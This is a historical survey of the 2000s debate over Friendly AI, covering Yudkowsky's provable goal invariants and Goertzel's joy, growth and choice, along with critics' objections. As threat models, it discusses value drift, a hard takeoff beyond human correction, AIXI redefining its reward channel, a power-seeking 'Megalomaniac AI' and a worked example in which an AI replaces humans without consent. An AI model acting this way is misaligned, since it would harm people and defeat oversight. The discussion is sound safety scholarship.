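# Raising an ethical AI: the experiential alternative to provably Friendly AI, 2002 to 2008

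## The Friendly AI programme and its critics, 2000 to 2008

Friendly AI is a programme for building artificial intelligence whose goals stay good for people however intelligent the machine becomes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher, set it out in 2001 for the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Over the following years, Ben Goertzel, J. Storrs Hall and Richard Loosemore each proposed another way to make a machine ethical. Their proposals relied on broad values, a conscience or a system of motives, and on what the machine would learn from experience. Goertzel and Loosemore also doubted that the assurance Yudkowsky came to ask for was possible. Most of the argument took place on SL4 and the AGI list, two email lists whose members included people trying to build such a machine.

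### Why the values of an unbuilt machine seemed urgent

The machine in question was an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a still hypothetical AI able to learn and reason across most domains, as people can. In *Thoughts on AI Morality*, Goertzel (2002) argued that an AGI's ethics would matter because it would act on its own account. He did not think this was true of existing software, since people operated it and any immoral act by a program was one that some person had set it up to do.

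Many on the lists expected more than that. An AI that could program could work on its own code to try to make itself more intelligent, and the improved version would be better at the next round of improvement. Yudkowsky called an AI designed to do this a seed AI. If the gains compounded quickly, the system would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in minutes to months, which list members called a hard takeoff. In a soft takeoff, the same rise would take years. Goertzel thought a hard takeoff was plausible, but he said that no one could estimate the exponent of the growth curve and that some unforeseen limit might flatten it.

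One worry is that people may have no power to correct a machine with bad values after a hard takeoff. Another is value drift, a gradual change in what a machine is trying to achieve. To avoid it, a machine that starts with good values has to keep them while it rewrites everything else about itself.

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) argued that the designer of a Friendly AI should plan for scenarios that may never happen, as the engineer of a toll bridge does. A cautious accountant assumes that half the expected traffic will turn up, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it heavy trucks. Similarly, the designer should assume that takeoff lasts weeks or hours, that no human advice arrives while the system is changing, that the system commands advanced nanotechnology, and that nobody can shut down a faulty first version. Yudkowsky also believed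 that a very fast takeoff was the most likely outcome, but his engineering argument depends on the stakes, not on that belief. He wrote that, by simple arithmetic, a 0.1% chance of the superhuman case deserves as much weight as the certainty of an AI that runs a city's traffic. He did not apply the arithmetic strictly, and concluded from it only that stakes count as well as probabilities.

Yudkowsky's historical example was Eurisko, a self-modifying program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. Before the first atomic test, physicists calculated whether the bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and allegedly put the chance at three in a million. As far as he knew, no one made a comparable check before Lenat switched Eurisko on. Its only safeguard was that a hard takeoff happened to be impossible.

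### The goal system of *Creating Friendly AI*

Yudkowsky proposed a goal system with Friendliness as its sole supergoal. The system values a supergoal for its own sake, and values subgoals only because it predicts that they will lead to a supergoal. Improving itself and keeping itself running are subgoals, because both let a Friendly AI do more good later.

Yudkowsky defined desirability as "leads-to-supergoal-ness", so an action that does not lead to the supergoal is not desirable to the AI, and Friendliness never has to compete with other desires. Suppose that action C usually brings about B, and B usually brings about the supergoal A, but C never brings about A. Then B is desirable but C is not. A means has value only while the AI predicts that it will lead to the end, so the AI should drop the means when that prediction fails. Yudkowsky warned programmers against the shortcut of making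 self-improvement a second supergoal. He said they should instead ask why they wanted the AI to improve itself, and give it that reason.

Yudkowsky's working summary of Friendliness was "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", and he assumed for most purposes that a Friendly AI would respect and help fulfil what individuals want for themselves. But he thought this content was a small part of the job, and he expected the programmers to get some of it wrong. He divided the work into three problems: content, or having the AI decide a given case correctly; acquisition, or building an AI that can learn Friendliness; and structure, or building one that wants to learn it. He said that only structure was peculiar to Friendly AI, and he considered endless lists of prohibitions beside the point.

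Yudkowsky's design depended on teaching the machine, and he described the teaching in some detail. The common account of the dispute, in which he wanted to write a fixed rule into the machine and his critics wanted to raise it like a child, is therefore wrong about him.

It worked through evidence. The AI was to treat a programmer's statement as an observation and update on it by Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new data. In his worked example the AI gives a 10% probability to the claim that curiosity leads to discoveries. It also expects that its programmer will affirm the claim 90% of the time if it is true, and one time in ten thousand if it is false. The programmer affirms it. The new probability is

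(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.999.

After one sentence from a trusted teacher, the AI moves from doubt to near certainty and begins to pursue curiosity as a means to Friendliness. Yudkowsky conceded that he had made up the numbers, but said the proportions mattered.

Teaching could also shape the supergoal. The AI would treat its current description of Friendliness as a hypothesis that might be mistaken, a feature Yudkowsky called external reference semantics. When a programmer types that the AI has or has not been Friendly, the AI adjusts the hypothesis. It then has to learn that the keystrokes themselves do not define Friendliness. Yudkowsky imagined a programmer who types "Fierndly" and corrects it, from which the AI can infer that the programmer has an intention the typing may fail to express. Later the programmers correct factual errors in their own thinking, and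 the AI learns that intentions can also rest on mistakes. Finally, it discusses philosophy with its teachers and works out the reasons behind their judgments, so that it can tell when they have reasoned badly. Yudkowsky wrote that, given a good enough structure, a teacher with no theory of ethics, working on gut instinct, might do as well as an expert. He stressed "might" because an AI with no strong initial ideas about what to absorb could go wrong in several obvious ways.

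In his 2002 essay, Goertzel reported that Yudkowsky did not think anyone could program Friendliness as a set of rules and wanted to keep a young AI away from the Internet until it understood Friendliness well enough. Goertzel planned much the same training for his own system.

### Three critics with three different claims

Goertzel and Yudkowsky disagreed about which values belonged at the top of an AI's goal system. Goertzel, a mathematician by training, led the company that was building an AGI called Novamente. He admired Yudkowsky's work at first, and *Creating Friendly AI* carries his endorsement: "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years". A year later he objected that being good to humans was too concrete a value to sit above all the others. He thought a radically nonhuman mind would find it unnatural and would rearrange its values as it rewrote itself. He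 preferred to put broad, abstract values at the top, which by 2004 had become joy, growth and choice, and to teach kindness to humans beneath them. Goertzel acknowledged that neither man could show he was right. He wrote that Yudkowsky apparently thought the chance of a ruinous change in the goal system was fairly low, that he himself thought it extremely high, and that no science existed that could settle the matter. He offered "no guarantee" for his own design, only better odds, and wanted experiments with moderately intelligent systems before anyone spoke with confidence.

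Hall, a computer scientist best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed that builders give a machine a conscience. His essay *Ethics for Machines* (2000) predates Yudkowsky's treatise, and his book *Beyond AI* (2007) is subtitled "Creating the Conscience of the Machine".

Writing as a cognitive scientist, Loosemore (2005) assumed in *On the dangers of AI (Phase 2)* that a seed AI would have an intelligence and an underlying motivational system that determines what the intelligence feels compelled to do. The default motive would be curiosity, without which the system "just lies in the crib and dribbles". He also argued, in a form the other two had not, that a working AGI would be a complex system in the technical sense, meaning that no one could derive its overall behaviour from the rules its parts follow, and so no one could guarantee its Friendliness.

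The three did not form a school, and an answer to one may not answer the others. Goertzel and Loosemore differed even on unpredictability, where they sound most alike. Goertzel defined an unpredictable emergent behaviour as one that we could in principle predict from the parts, but only with an enormous amount of computing. Loosemore (2005), in *The Relevance of Complex Systems*, held that no analytic mathematics can derive such behaviour from the parts. A cleverer method or a more orderly design could therefore make the prediction feasible if Goertzel is right, but not if Loosemore is.

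### What "provably Friendly" meant

*Creating Friendly AI* bases the decision to launch on a comparison of risks. A Friendly AI should be no more likely to fail morally than a human mind copied into a computer and enhanced to superintelligence. If it is not clearly that good, the extra risk of launching the current design instead of a later one should be small compared with the risk of a catastrophe in the meantime from military nanotechnology, biological warfare or an unfriendly AI. Yudkowsky wrote that nothing could "possibly be guaranteed" about an infant AI that lacked real understanding and suddenly took off.

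People were discussing proof on SL4 by 27 May 2004 at the latest. That day a member who signed as Metaqualia (2004) posted *A conversation on Friendliness*, a chat between Yudkowsky and someone called James, with a mocking paraphrase under each line. James used the phrase "provably safe" when he said that he could not see how to build such a thing. Yudkowsky replied by describing a method. It starts with an invariant, a precisely stated property that must remain true through every change. The next step is to construct a process that obeys the invariant by deduction and builds a successor only if it can prove that the successor will obey it too.

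James asked how anyone could prove that the invariant would have the right effects in all cases. Yudkowsky conceded most of the point, saying that an AI's actions in the outside world have uncertain results and that a proof can cover only the parts of reality the AI controls almost perfectly, "such as your own transistors". He said the hard part was finding an invariant that people would recognise as Friendly if it held. An AI whose invariant rewards smiling humans might please people while it is young and weak. Once powerful, it might best satisfy the same invariant by filling the universe with tiny smiley faces, and the proof would still be valid.

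By October Yudkowsky had run into a mathematical problem. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had described a Gödel Machine, a program that rewrites any part of itself once it has proved that the change is an improvement. In *A difficulty with AI reflectivity*, Yudkowsky (2004) argued that to replace its own proof checker, the program must prove that, for any statement P, if the new checker accepts P, then P is true. But theorems by Gödel and Löb show that a consistent system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. Goertzel suggested a weaker test, in which the program proves only that if the new checker accepts P, either P is true or the old checker would have accepted it too. Wei Dai, another participant, thought it enough to prove that the old and new checkers accept the same theorems, because the purpose of the change was speed.

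Yudkowsky answered that a faster copy is an improvement only if the original was doing something good. A machine that repeatedly gives itself an electric shock gains nothing by doing so twice as fast. He outlined a fix in which a separate test would allow a new checker to accept only what the old one would have accepted. But this meant hard-wiring part of a machine that was supposed to be able to rewrite all of itself, and he did not consider the fix good enough for a seed AI.

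Three months later, Yudkowsky (2005) gave the clearest statement of the programme in *Technical definitions of FAI*. He defined Friendliness, in the technical sense, as an invariant "which you can prove a recursively self-improving optimizer obeys". He listed four tasks: specify a class of invariants for which such proofs are possible; design a self-improving system that proves it follows a given one; find a verified way of turning a human intention into an invariant; and intend something good. The first two are about mathematics and code. Someone could complete both and still build a disastrous system, as he showed with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reward-seeking agent. A version of AIXI might provably maximise its reward channel for ever by redefining the channel as a counter inside itself. He did not expect near certainty for the third task, which links what programmers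 mean to what they write, and mentioned a figure of 90%.

"Provably Friendly" therefore described a design whose goals could be proven to survive its own revisions, not one proven to make the future go well. Yudkowsky's 2008 blog post *What I Think, If Not Why* shows why he wanted this narrower proof. In it he asked for techniques that would protect an AI's values through a billion successive self-modifications. If each modification had a one-in-a-billion chance of corrupting the values, they would survive all billion only about 37% of the time, and no amount of ordinary testing can show that a modification is even that safe.

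In 2005, critics of the idea often attacked a stronger claim than Yudkowsky had made. Loosemore wrote in September that "absolutely guaranteeing" a Friendly AI was impossible by Yudkowsky's route, though he allowed that there might be other indications of Friendliness. Yudkowsky had asked for less than an absolute guarantee in January, but the objection also applies to his narrower claim. If no one can derive a system's overall behaviour from its parts, a proof about its code may be of little use in predicting what its goals will become.

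Michael Wilson's *Is complex emergence necessary for AGI?* (2005) was the fullest reply from the Friendly AI side. Wilson shared the Institute's aims but spoke mainly for himself. He wrote that the AI's goals had to stay within a certain region, but that any amount of emergent behaviour was welcome inside those bounds, and no one needed to predict what the AI would think or do. He separated this question of structure from the question of content, where he was sceptical of Yudkowsky's own ideas. He classed joy, growth and choice as one more proposal about content, so one could accept Goertzel's values and still demand verification. Wilson admitted that this demand ruled out many of the most powerful techniques he knew, including the usual genetic algorithms and some neural networks. He agreed that if verification proved impossible, development should go ahead with the best probabilistic methods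 available, perhaps after work on enhancing human intelligence.

A month later Loosemore said that "proofs are for mathematicians". Wilson (2005), in *Loosemore's Proposal*, answered that an AGI open to formal verification would simply look more like software than like an organism. Loosemore then called the Institute's work armchair speculation. In a second message that day, Wilson admitted he had no formal theory of Friendly AI, but said he could see the Institute making steady progress on the precursors of one. Nobody had such a theory at the height of the quarrel, when the two sides were arguing about whether one could exist.

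Goertzel was less hostile to proof than this exchange might suggest. The list of *Essays* on his website includes two on self-improving, theorem-proving AI, one about systems that "Pursue Specified Goals". The list doesn't date most of the essays, so the years given below for his 2004 and 2006 essays come from *Corrigendum* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015).

### The main texts in order

- 2000: Hall, *Ethics for Machines*.
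- June 2001: Yudkowsky, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*.
- May 2002: Goertzel, *Thoughts on AI Morality*, which grew partly out of two years of discussion on SL4.
- 2004: Goertzel, *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* and *Growth, Choice and Joy*.
- January 2005: Yudkowsky, *Technical definitions of FAI*.
- August to October 2005: Loosemore's messages to SL4 on motivation, complex systems and proof. Loosemore (2006), in *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4*, reissued the complexity argument the following August, with a postscript conceding that a full AGI might turn out not to be complex in his sense.
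- 2006: Goertzel, an essay on the limits that the complexity of the world seems to place on AI Friendliness.
- 2007: Hall, *Beyond AI*; Loosemore, *Complex Systems, Artificial Intelligence and Theoretical Psychology*, a book chapter.
- 2008: Yudkowsky, *What I Think, If Not Why*.

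## Choosing the values: Goertzel's joy, growth and choice

In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, Goertzel (2004) proposed that a machine raised to be ethical should try to increase joy, growth and choice throughout the universe. He called this the Principle of Voluntary Joyous Growth.

Goertzel took the word "Transcension" from a novel by Damien Broderick and used it for any fundamental change that technology makes in the nature of life and mind, whether it takes a day or ten thousand years. He wanted values that could still guide events afterwards, when the most powerful minds might not be human. They had to be very general but definite enough to rule something out. He began with the simplest candidate he could find and revised it twice.

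### From happiness to Voluntary Joyous Growth

The simplest candidate was to maximise the total happiness in the universe. Nobody has a good definition of happiness, but Goertzel thought the machine could make finding one part of its task. It bothered him that the universe with the most happiness might be a single unending wave of bliss, with no thought, life or people in it. Metaqualia, the SL4 member, apparently liked the idea.

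He therefore added growth, meaning an increase in the amount and complexity of the patterns in the universe. Unchanging bliss creates no new patterns, so it doesn't count as growth. But joy and growth together are dangerous for people. Humans are much less happy than a mind could be, and the matter in their bodies and cities might support happier and more inventive minds. Goertzel wrote that we are "basically begging to be transcended" and called this version of the principle un-Friendly in Yudkowsky's sense. A machine that followed it could painlessly kill unhappy or unproductive people and replace them with better minds.

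Goertzel then added choice, which made the final version "Maximize happiness, growth and choice". The machine should let sentient beings decide their own destiny, even if they choose unhappiness or stagnation. If it calculated that the mass and energy now devoted to humans would produce more joy and growth if used differently, it would still have to take account of the people who preferred to stay as they were.

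Goertzel also considered putting choice first. In that variant, the machine grants every choice it can and considers joy and growth only when choices conflict. He imagined a universe whose inhabitants all decide to live alone in simulated video-game worlds. Their choices never conflict, so the machine has no reason to act even if they remain miserable and stagnant forever. He counted this against the variant and preferred to rank the three values equally, so that a big enough gain in joy and growth can outweigh somebody's choice.

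Philip Sutton, who read a draft, asked why the list did not include preserving what already exists. Goertzel admitted that he did not value preservation for its own sake. He thought people could protect what they love through their choices, and he expected the universe to have room for both old and new patterns. If all matter ever belonged to patterns that somebody cherished, he would favor growth over preservation.

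Goertzel's exchange with Rafal Smigrodzki on SL4 helped show why choice had to be on the list. Smigrodzki had proposed a rule for making rules: "Find rules that will be accepted." Goertzel argued that this implies most of his own principle, because only minds with a will can accept or refuse a rule, they will tend to accept what makes them happy, and they will often misjudge what makes them happy unless their knowledge and intelligence grow. Smigrodzki then offered a more abstract version that required only goals and rules that achieve them. Goertzel pointed out that a consistent plan only a psychopath would accept meets this requirement, since rules that nobody has to accept can have almost any content.

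### How much choice has to weigh

A machine can't always maximise joy, growth and choice at once. Goertzel said that in practice one has to maximise a weighted average of the three, and that different weightings lead to different outcomes, but he never settled on the weights.

An example shows how much depends on them. Suppose a superhuman AI can either leave humans as they are or replace them, without their consent, with happier, more creative minds. The scores below are invented, on a scale of one to ten.

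| Option | Joy | Growth | Choice | Total at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave humans as they are | 5 | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| Replace them without consent | 9 | 9 | 1 | 19 |

At equal weights, replacing humans scores 19 and leaving them alone scores 17. If joy and growth each have a weight of 1 and choice has a weight of w, leaving humans alone scores 8 + 9w and replacing them scores 18 + w. Humans therefore survive only if choice has more than 1.25 times the weight of joy or growth. Someone who sets w at 1.2 would replace humans and someone who sets it at 1.3 would leave them alone, yet both can claim to follow Voluntary Joyous Growth.

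The threshold depends on the scores, and a ten-point scale probably makes it look too low, because growth in pattern has no obvious ceiling. If the replacements scored 90 for growth instead of 9, choice would need a weight above 11.4 to save the humans. A weight that protects people from a moderately capable AI might therefore fail once the AI could produce more growth from the matter they are made of.

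The example leaves out the option of sparing the Earth and building the new minds elsewhere. That option might score 9 for joy, 8 for growth and 9 for choice, which easily beats replacement at equal weights. The weights matter most when the AI is short of space, or when it can reach its goals much sooner by using space people already occupy.

Goertzel had a separate rule for conflicts of will, which is less favorable to humans than the weighted average. When two beings want incompatible things, the machine should side with the one whose choice will lead to greater universal happiness and growth. Suppose the AI is itself a being with a will, and it wants the matter that humans are made of. The rule then decides between the AI and the humans on joy and growth alone. In the example the AI wins 18 to 8, however heavily choice is weighted. Putting choice first does not help the humans either,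 because that variant also uses joy and growth to settle conflicts of will. Goertzel wrote elsewhere in the essay that the choices of individual humans would be respected and "figured into the equation" even if joy and growth favored a different outcome, but he did not explain how to combine that with the rule for conflicts.

### Whether compassion follows

Goertzel's list leaves out kindness, which is odd in a proposal for an ethical machine. He considered including compassion but decided that it followed from the other values. In a universe of beings who respect each other's choices and want more joy and growth, being good to others is usually an effective way to get their help. If the machine cannot dissolve a mind that is doing badly, it also has a reason to help that mind do better.

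He supported this with a story about evolution. In a small tribe, each member is more likely to survive if the others are alive and healthy, whether or not they are relatives. Natural selection should therefore favour people who are fairly kind to their neighbours. He expected only moderate compassion to arise this way, much less than the Buddha or Mother Teresa showed.

This argument assumes that an individual needs other people, as a member of a tribe does, but a superhuman AI may need nothing from humans. Goertzel noticed a milder form of the problem in human societies. He found it harder to see how compassion would evolve in a country like modern America, where an individual has less direct reason to be kind. He suspected that without compassion such a society would collapse into anarchy and then into tribes, where compassion would evolve again. An AI that could manage without people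 would not go through that collapse.

Eight months later, Goertzel (2004) tried another derivation in *Universal Ethics*. He started from a property he called pattern-sympathy, meaning that a pattern is more likely to occur in a system if it has appeared there before. He treated a mind as a bundle of patterns, each of which tends to keep itself going, so a mind will tend to look after other minds that contain many of the same patterns. This fits the observation that people are most compassionate towards those who resemble them. It also explains why people care about those they have long been involved with, because a relationship creates new patterns that both people share.

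This is discouraging for people who have to live alongside a superhuman AI. The AI would resemble them very little, and Goertzel saw "little hope" that it would care more than slightly about preserving human beings in particular. His remedy was to make sure it had a really big universe to play in, so that caring slightly would be enough. The point about involvement is a bit more hopeful, since a machine that people had raised would share a history with them, but Goertzel did not pursue it.

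Goertzel also thought that maximal compassion was compatible with joy but not with growth or choice. If the universe can hold only a finite number of patterns, a machine that protected every existing one would leave no room for new ones. So even if compassion follows from the three values, they also limit it, most tightly where resources are scarce.

### The case against humaneness

Yudkowsky's standard at the time was instead humaneness, which he distinguished from being human in a 2003 message that Goertzel quoted. He wrote that Hitler was a human monster, while Gandhi was remarkable for being humane. In his view, human nature contains tribalism as well as empathy and a sense of fairness, and "humane" is what we humans wish we were.

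Goertzel was not sure that he had understood Yudkowsky's theory of humaneness. Yudkowsky had told him that an earlier draft did not do the theory justice, and had also denied that humaneness was an ethical principle. Goertzel therefore criticized a theory he thought was similar, which he named "Humane AI". According to this theory, an ethical system is humane to the extent that people, on average, would call it good after careful thought and discussion.

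Goertzel doubted that this picks out one definite set of values, because the result might depend on how different people's wishes were added up. He worried more about what the majority would put in. Most people, he wrote, regard belief in God as a good and important part of human nature, so it would count as humane. He thought this belief was ethically undesirable and considered it his responsibility to keep it out of any AGI. He knew this might sound "bizarrely egomaniacal". In his defence, he said that the mass of humanity had changed its mind about ethics many times and had often believed that slavery was right.

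A defender of humaneness can answer that the definition requires careful thought, and that those majorities had not thought carefully enough. Goertzel accepted that this might be right, but he knew of no political institution that could lead all of humanity through such a process, and an AI that led it would need some values to begin with. He thought an AI that started with Voluntary Joyous Growth was more likely to make people wiser than one that started with human nature as it is.

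One might instead ask what humans would wish to be if they were wiser. Goertzel replied that someone must then define "wiser", which requires an ethical standard beyond what humans are or wish they were. His objection is good if "wiser" means having better values, but weaker if it means only knowing more facts and having longer to think. Even then, people may disagree about what counts as thinking well.

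Goertzel accepted that no one can choose their ultimate ethical premises by reason, and that at some point a person has to pick. He also admitted that in picking joy, growth and choice he was projecting his own culture onto the transhuman future. American culture emphasises individual choice, progress and pleasure more than the cultures of China, Arabia or the Mbuti pygmies do. He suggested that perhaps the cultures doing most to bring about the Transcension ought to have the philosophy that suits it best. That is a weak defence, because people who are good at building a technology are not necessarily good at deciding what it is for.

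Goertzel hoped that a broad group of people would choose the values together, rather than have him impose his list. He was unsure about Bill Hibbard's suggestion that they do so through American-style democracy. But a broad group would presumably include many of the believers whose influence he wanted to keep out of the machine.

### Values as attractors of the universe

Goertzel had one argument for joy, growth and choice that did not depend on his own tastes. He thought that some ethical principles seem convincing partly because they are attractors, patterns that a changing system tends to settle into from many different starting points. He thought these principles turn up in many complex systems, not only in human minds, and he expected them to be the abstract principles most likely to last while a machine rewrote itself.

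His evidence came mostly from natural history. Patterns give rise to further patterns, so a universe that has begun to grow will probably keep growing, a point he credited to Jef Albright of SL4. Evolution has produced creatures with stronger and stronger wills, which have helped them survive. If people have a deeper capacity for joy than pigs or trilobites, evolution has also produced more joy. From this he concluded that, other things being equal, an ethical principle is better if it is in harmony with the attractors that guide the universe.

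The evidence for a trend toward joy is thin. An animal that can feel more joy may also be able to suffer more, and Goertzel counted only the joy. Even if he was right about all three trends, it would not follow that joy, growth and choice are good. Parasitism has evolved many times from different starting points, and few people would call it an ethical principle for that reason.

Goertzel supplied an even better counterexample himself. He thought that a "Megalomaniac AI", which seizes all the computing power it can reach, might also be an attractor. Lust for power is simple and abstract, and once a machine had it, it would probably survive repeated self-modification. He was not very worried, because he believed that few starting points lead there and that somebody would probably have to program the lust for power deliberately. That is a reason to think such a machine unlikely, but anyone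 who thinks it bad must be using some standard other than durability.

Philosophers have often used the same natural history for the opposite purpose, to challenge our values in what are called evolutionary debunking arguments. If our ancestors came to prize something because prizing it helped them reproduce, we would feel drawn to it whether or not it was really good. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) applies these arguments to the problem of giving AI the right values. Such arguments do not prove that joy or choice is worthless, but they make it hard to treat evolution's record as evidence that either is good.

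The attractor argument is also in tension with the project of choosing values at all. Early in the essay, Goertzel listed three possibilities: what people do now might determine which of several very different futures they reach, every path might lead to the same state, or humanity might join a realm that other minds already occupy. He had no idea how likely each was. If every path leads to joy, growth and choice, nobody needs to build them in. If several attractors are possible, the builder's decision matters a great deal, but being an attractor can't be the reason for picking one set of values, because all the candidates are attractors.

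Goertzel took the idea of harmony with nature as far as human extinction. In nature the old gives way to the new, and he thought Friendly AI went against this. He imagined humanity recognising that its time had come and choosing a good death, as Nietzsche thought a mature individual should. He immediately added that he was being outrageous on purpose and would never act against his own species. He also noted that Voluntary Joyous Growth, because it values choice, does not favour extinguishing beings without their permission.

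### What happened to choice

Goertzel kept the three values for years but repeatedly changed what they meant. In *The Hidden Pattern*, Goertzel (2006) defined all three in terms of pattern. Growth was still the creation of more and more pattern. According to his theory of consciousness, more intense patterns bring more intense experience, so a growing universe becomes more aware. Joy occurred when a system's response to achieving its goals overwhelmed the whole system. He distinguished a spiritual kind of joy, in which the overwhelming pattern embodies harmony between a mind and the world around it.

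Taken literally, the definition of ordinary joy would let a machine produce a lot of it by creating minds with very easy goals. Valuing growth would discourage this somewhat, since such minds might not do anything very new, but how much would again depend on the weights.

Of the three values, choice changed the most. In 2004 it required the machine to let existing beings decide their own fate. In 2006 Goertzel wrote that intelligent systems carry a model of many possible futures and use it to guide what they do. Valuing choice now meant valuing such systems, so a machine could increase choice by making more and better planners. In the illustrative example, the minds that replace humanity would be excellent planners, so replacement might score 9 for choice instead of 1. The two options would then be equal on choice, and replacement would win at every possible weight.

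The book also weakened the claim that the universe favours choice. Goertzel now distinguished universal ethics, the partial compassion that he thought follows from the way patterns persist, from particular ethics such as his own. He wrote that choice and freedom are "not really universe-level properties", and belong to particular kinds of system such as human minds. He said he had chosen his values knowing that they were defined only relative to the human patterns in his own brain. This position was more modest than that of the 2004 essay, but it meant that choice, the one value that had protected people who did not want to be replaced, was no longer grounded in the nature of the universe.

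Goertzel made a similar point in *Joy, Growth and Choice* (2009), a blog draft for a book. He wrote that a cosmos could have growth and joy without any individuals in it, but that choice requires individual minds. This made the individual central to the value of choice again. It also made choice look fragile, because he had suggested in *The Hidden Pattern* that a superhuman mind might do without the illusion of being a single self, and that individuality might not survive. In the finished book, *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010), Goertzel recommended joy, growth and freedom "for oneself and all beings", and said that nobody could prove such a system of values correct.

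In March 2011 Goertzel thought he had finally found a clean explanation of why these three values were basic. In the blog post *Joy, Growth and Choice (revisited, hopefully clarified)* he described growth as the change from present possibility into future actuality, as when a seed becomes a plant. He described choice as the change from future possibility into present actuality, when only some of the possible outcomes are selected. Growth alone would let everything flourish, and choice limits what does. He considered adding reflection, the appearance of the whole within a part, but decided that growth would bring it about anyway. He wrote that "Joy just is" and had no comparable explanation for it.

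The symmetry is attractive, but under this definition choice happens whenever a seed grows into one plant rather than another. Goertzel described human free will as only a particular manifestation of it. An AI that replaced humanity would also turn many possible futures into one actual one, and the definition doesn't require the AI to ask people first.

### Is human value too complex for a short list?

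The objections so far have mostly accepted that joy, growth and choice are the right things to want. Yudkowsky's *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), from the same year as Goertzel's post, argued against simple designs in general. He wrote that when people first hear about the problem of Friendly AI, they often propose a simple design they think will be enough. He believed the problem had a solution, but not a simple one. He thought a wise strategy would have the AI learn human values in detail, inherit them, and use them as the basis for further reflection.

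The philosopher William Frankena listed things that are good in themselves, beginning with life, consciousness and activity, then health and strength, then pleasures and satisfactions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* calls his list one of the most comprehensive that anyone has suggested. The LessWrong wiki article *Complexity of value* uses the list to make the objection. It argues that the items do not seem to reduce to one another, that many of them have no obvious simple definition that would separate the valuable cases from the worthless ones, and that nobody could write the list as one page of Python code. The article concedes that one cannot establish this for certain without first settling what makes something valuable at all.

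Goertzel's three values can cover more of Frankena's list than one might expect. Joy includes pleasures. Life, health and strength help people grow and choose, and people who want them for their own sake can choose them. But this argument works only while the machine respects people's choices, and that part of the principle weakened between 2004 and 2011.

Yudkowsky's favourite example of a missing value was boredom. He imagined a mind with almost every human value except the desire not to keep doing the same thing. It might find one excellent experience and repeat it forever. Voluntary Joyous Growth handles this case quite well, because repetition creates no new pattern. Goertzel had added growth to rule out a very similar outcome.

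A reader replied to the LessWrong announcement of the longer paper, *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*, that efficient machines do show boredom, at least while exploring a space of possibilities they mostly have not seen. Someone else asked whether this was like saying that a machine feels hunger if it needs to eat. Valuing growth in its own right would give a machine a reason to keep exploring after it has found the best option, whereas a machine that explores only to find that option has a reason to stop.

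But growth counts new patterns whether or not they are interesting, so a machine could generate endlessly more elaborate structures that no person would care about. Goertzel saw a version of this problem in 2006. His mathematics defines pattern in terms of simplicity, so the amount of joy, growth or choice depends on what the judging mind finds simple. An AI with a very different sense of simplicity would see growth in different places. He suggested making sure that the AI finds simple whatever humans find simple, so that it recognises growth wherever we do, but added that it might also see growth elsewhere. That is a serious gap if the AI is trying to maximise growth, because it can produce whichever kind is easiest to produce, and humans may not recognise that kind as growth.

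Yudkowsky gave a short list fairly similar to Goertzel's in his essay *In Praise of Boredom*. After warning that any such list was a fool's errand, he named sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the qualities whose loss would remove most of the future's value. Growth serves much the same purpose as boredom, joy presupposes some kind of consciousness, and Goertzel thought that a moderate sympathy would follow from his three values. But Yudkowsky treated his list as a few labels for something immensely complicated, while Goertzel thought his could serve as the top-level goals of a machine.

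Goertzel wrote that examples matter more than definitions in giving another mind an ethic, and that living through situations together matters most, so he did not expect his definitions of the three values to be enough. A machine raised this way would learn what "joy" means from people, along with a lot of detail that nobody had written down. Yudkowsky recommended a similar detailed inheritance. But Goertzel expected joy, growth and choice to gradually acquire meanings beyond their original human ones as the machine outgrew its teachers, and he was willing to let that happen. Yudkowsky thought that a future which lost touch with the human meanings would probably contain almost nothing worth having.

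## What to build in and what to teach

A builder who has chosen a list of values still has to get them into the machine. Goertzel addressed this problem in *Thoughts on AI Morality*, two years before he arrived at joy, growth and choice. He proposed writing the most abstract values into an AGI's program, which he called wiring them in, and teaching it the rest.

The values a builder has to supply depend on how the machine is made. A copy of a human brain would start with human values, including our aggression and selfishness. Someone who evolved an AGI from simple artificial organisms could let only the compassionate ones reproduce, though Goertzel didn't know whether that would ever lead to complex intelligence. He concentrated on machines that engineers design from scratch, partly because he was designing one. Such a machine starts with only the values its builders give it.

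Goertzel thought an AGI would be too fluid for its builders to program in moral rules, because it might delete the rules or interpret their words differently over time. Moral rules also vary widely among people who agree on the underlying values. Nearly everyone values human life, but most Americans accepted capital punishment and many other nations thought it barbaric. Goertzel called the shared values basic and the rules that cultures build on them derived. He argued that if people with the same biology arrive at such different rules, nobody should expect an AGI to arrive at those of modern Western culture by itself. He wanted builders to get the basic values right and then teach the derived ones.

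### Easy and Hard values

Goertzel sorted his basic values into Easy and Hard ones, according to how readily he thought someone could wire them in.

| Value | Group | How the machine would get it |
|---|---|---|
| Create new patterns | Easy | Wiring |
| Know a diverse set of patterns | Easy | Wiring |
| Preserve patterns that have proved useful | Easy | Wiring |
| Keep itself healthy | Easy | Wiring, perhaps only at first |
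| Preserve life | Hard | Teaching |
| Make other intelligent or living beings happy | Hard | Teaching |
| Value human happiness and existence | Hard | Teaching |

The Easy values are very abstract, so a program can measure them mathematically. It can count the patterns it has found, compare them with one another, or check how much memory it has left. The Hard values require a concept of life or happiness, which an infant AGI lacks. Goertzel thought these concepts were too subtle to write down in advance. He gave little chance of success to projects like Cyc, Lenat's attempt to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand.

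Compassion was among the Hard values, and in 2002 Goertzel considered it the key to getting AGIs to treat people well. He was less consistent about how he classified kindness to humans. He called Friendliness a Hard value in one passage, but in others he treated "be good to humans" as a derived rule, narrower than any of the Hard values.

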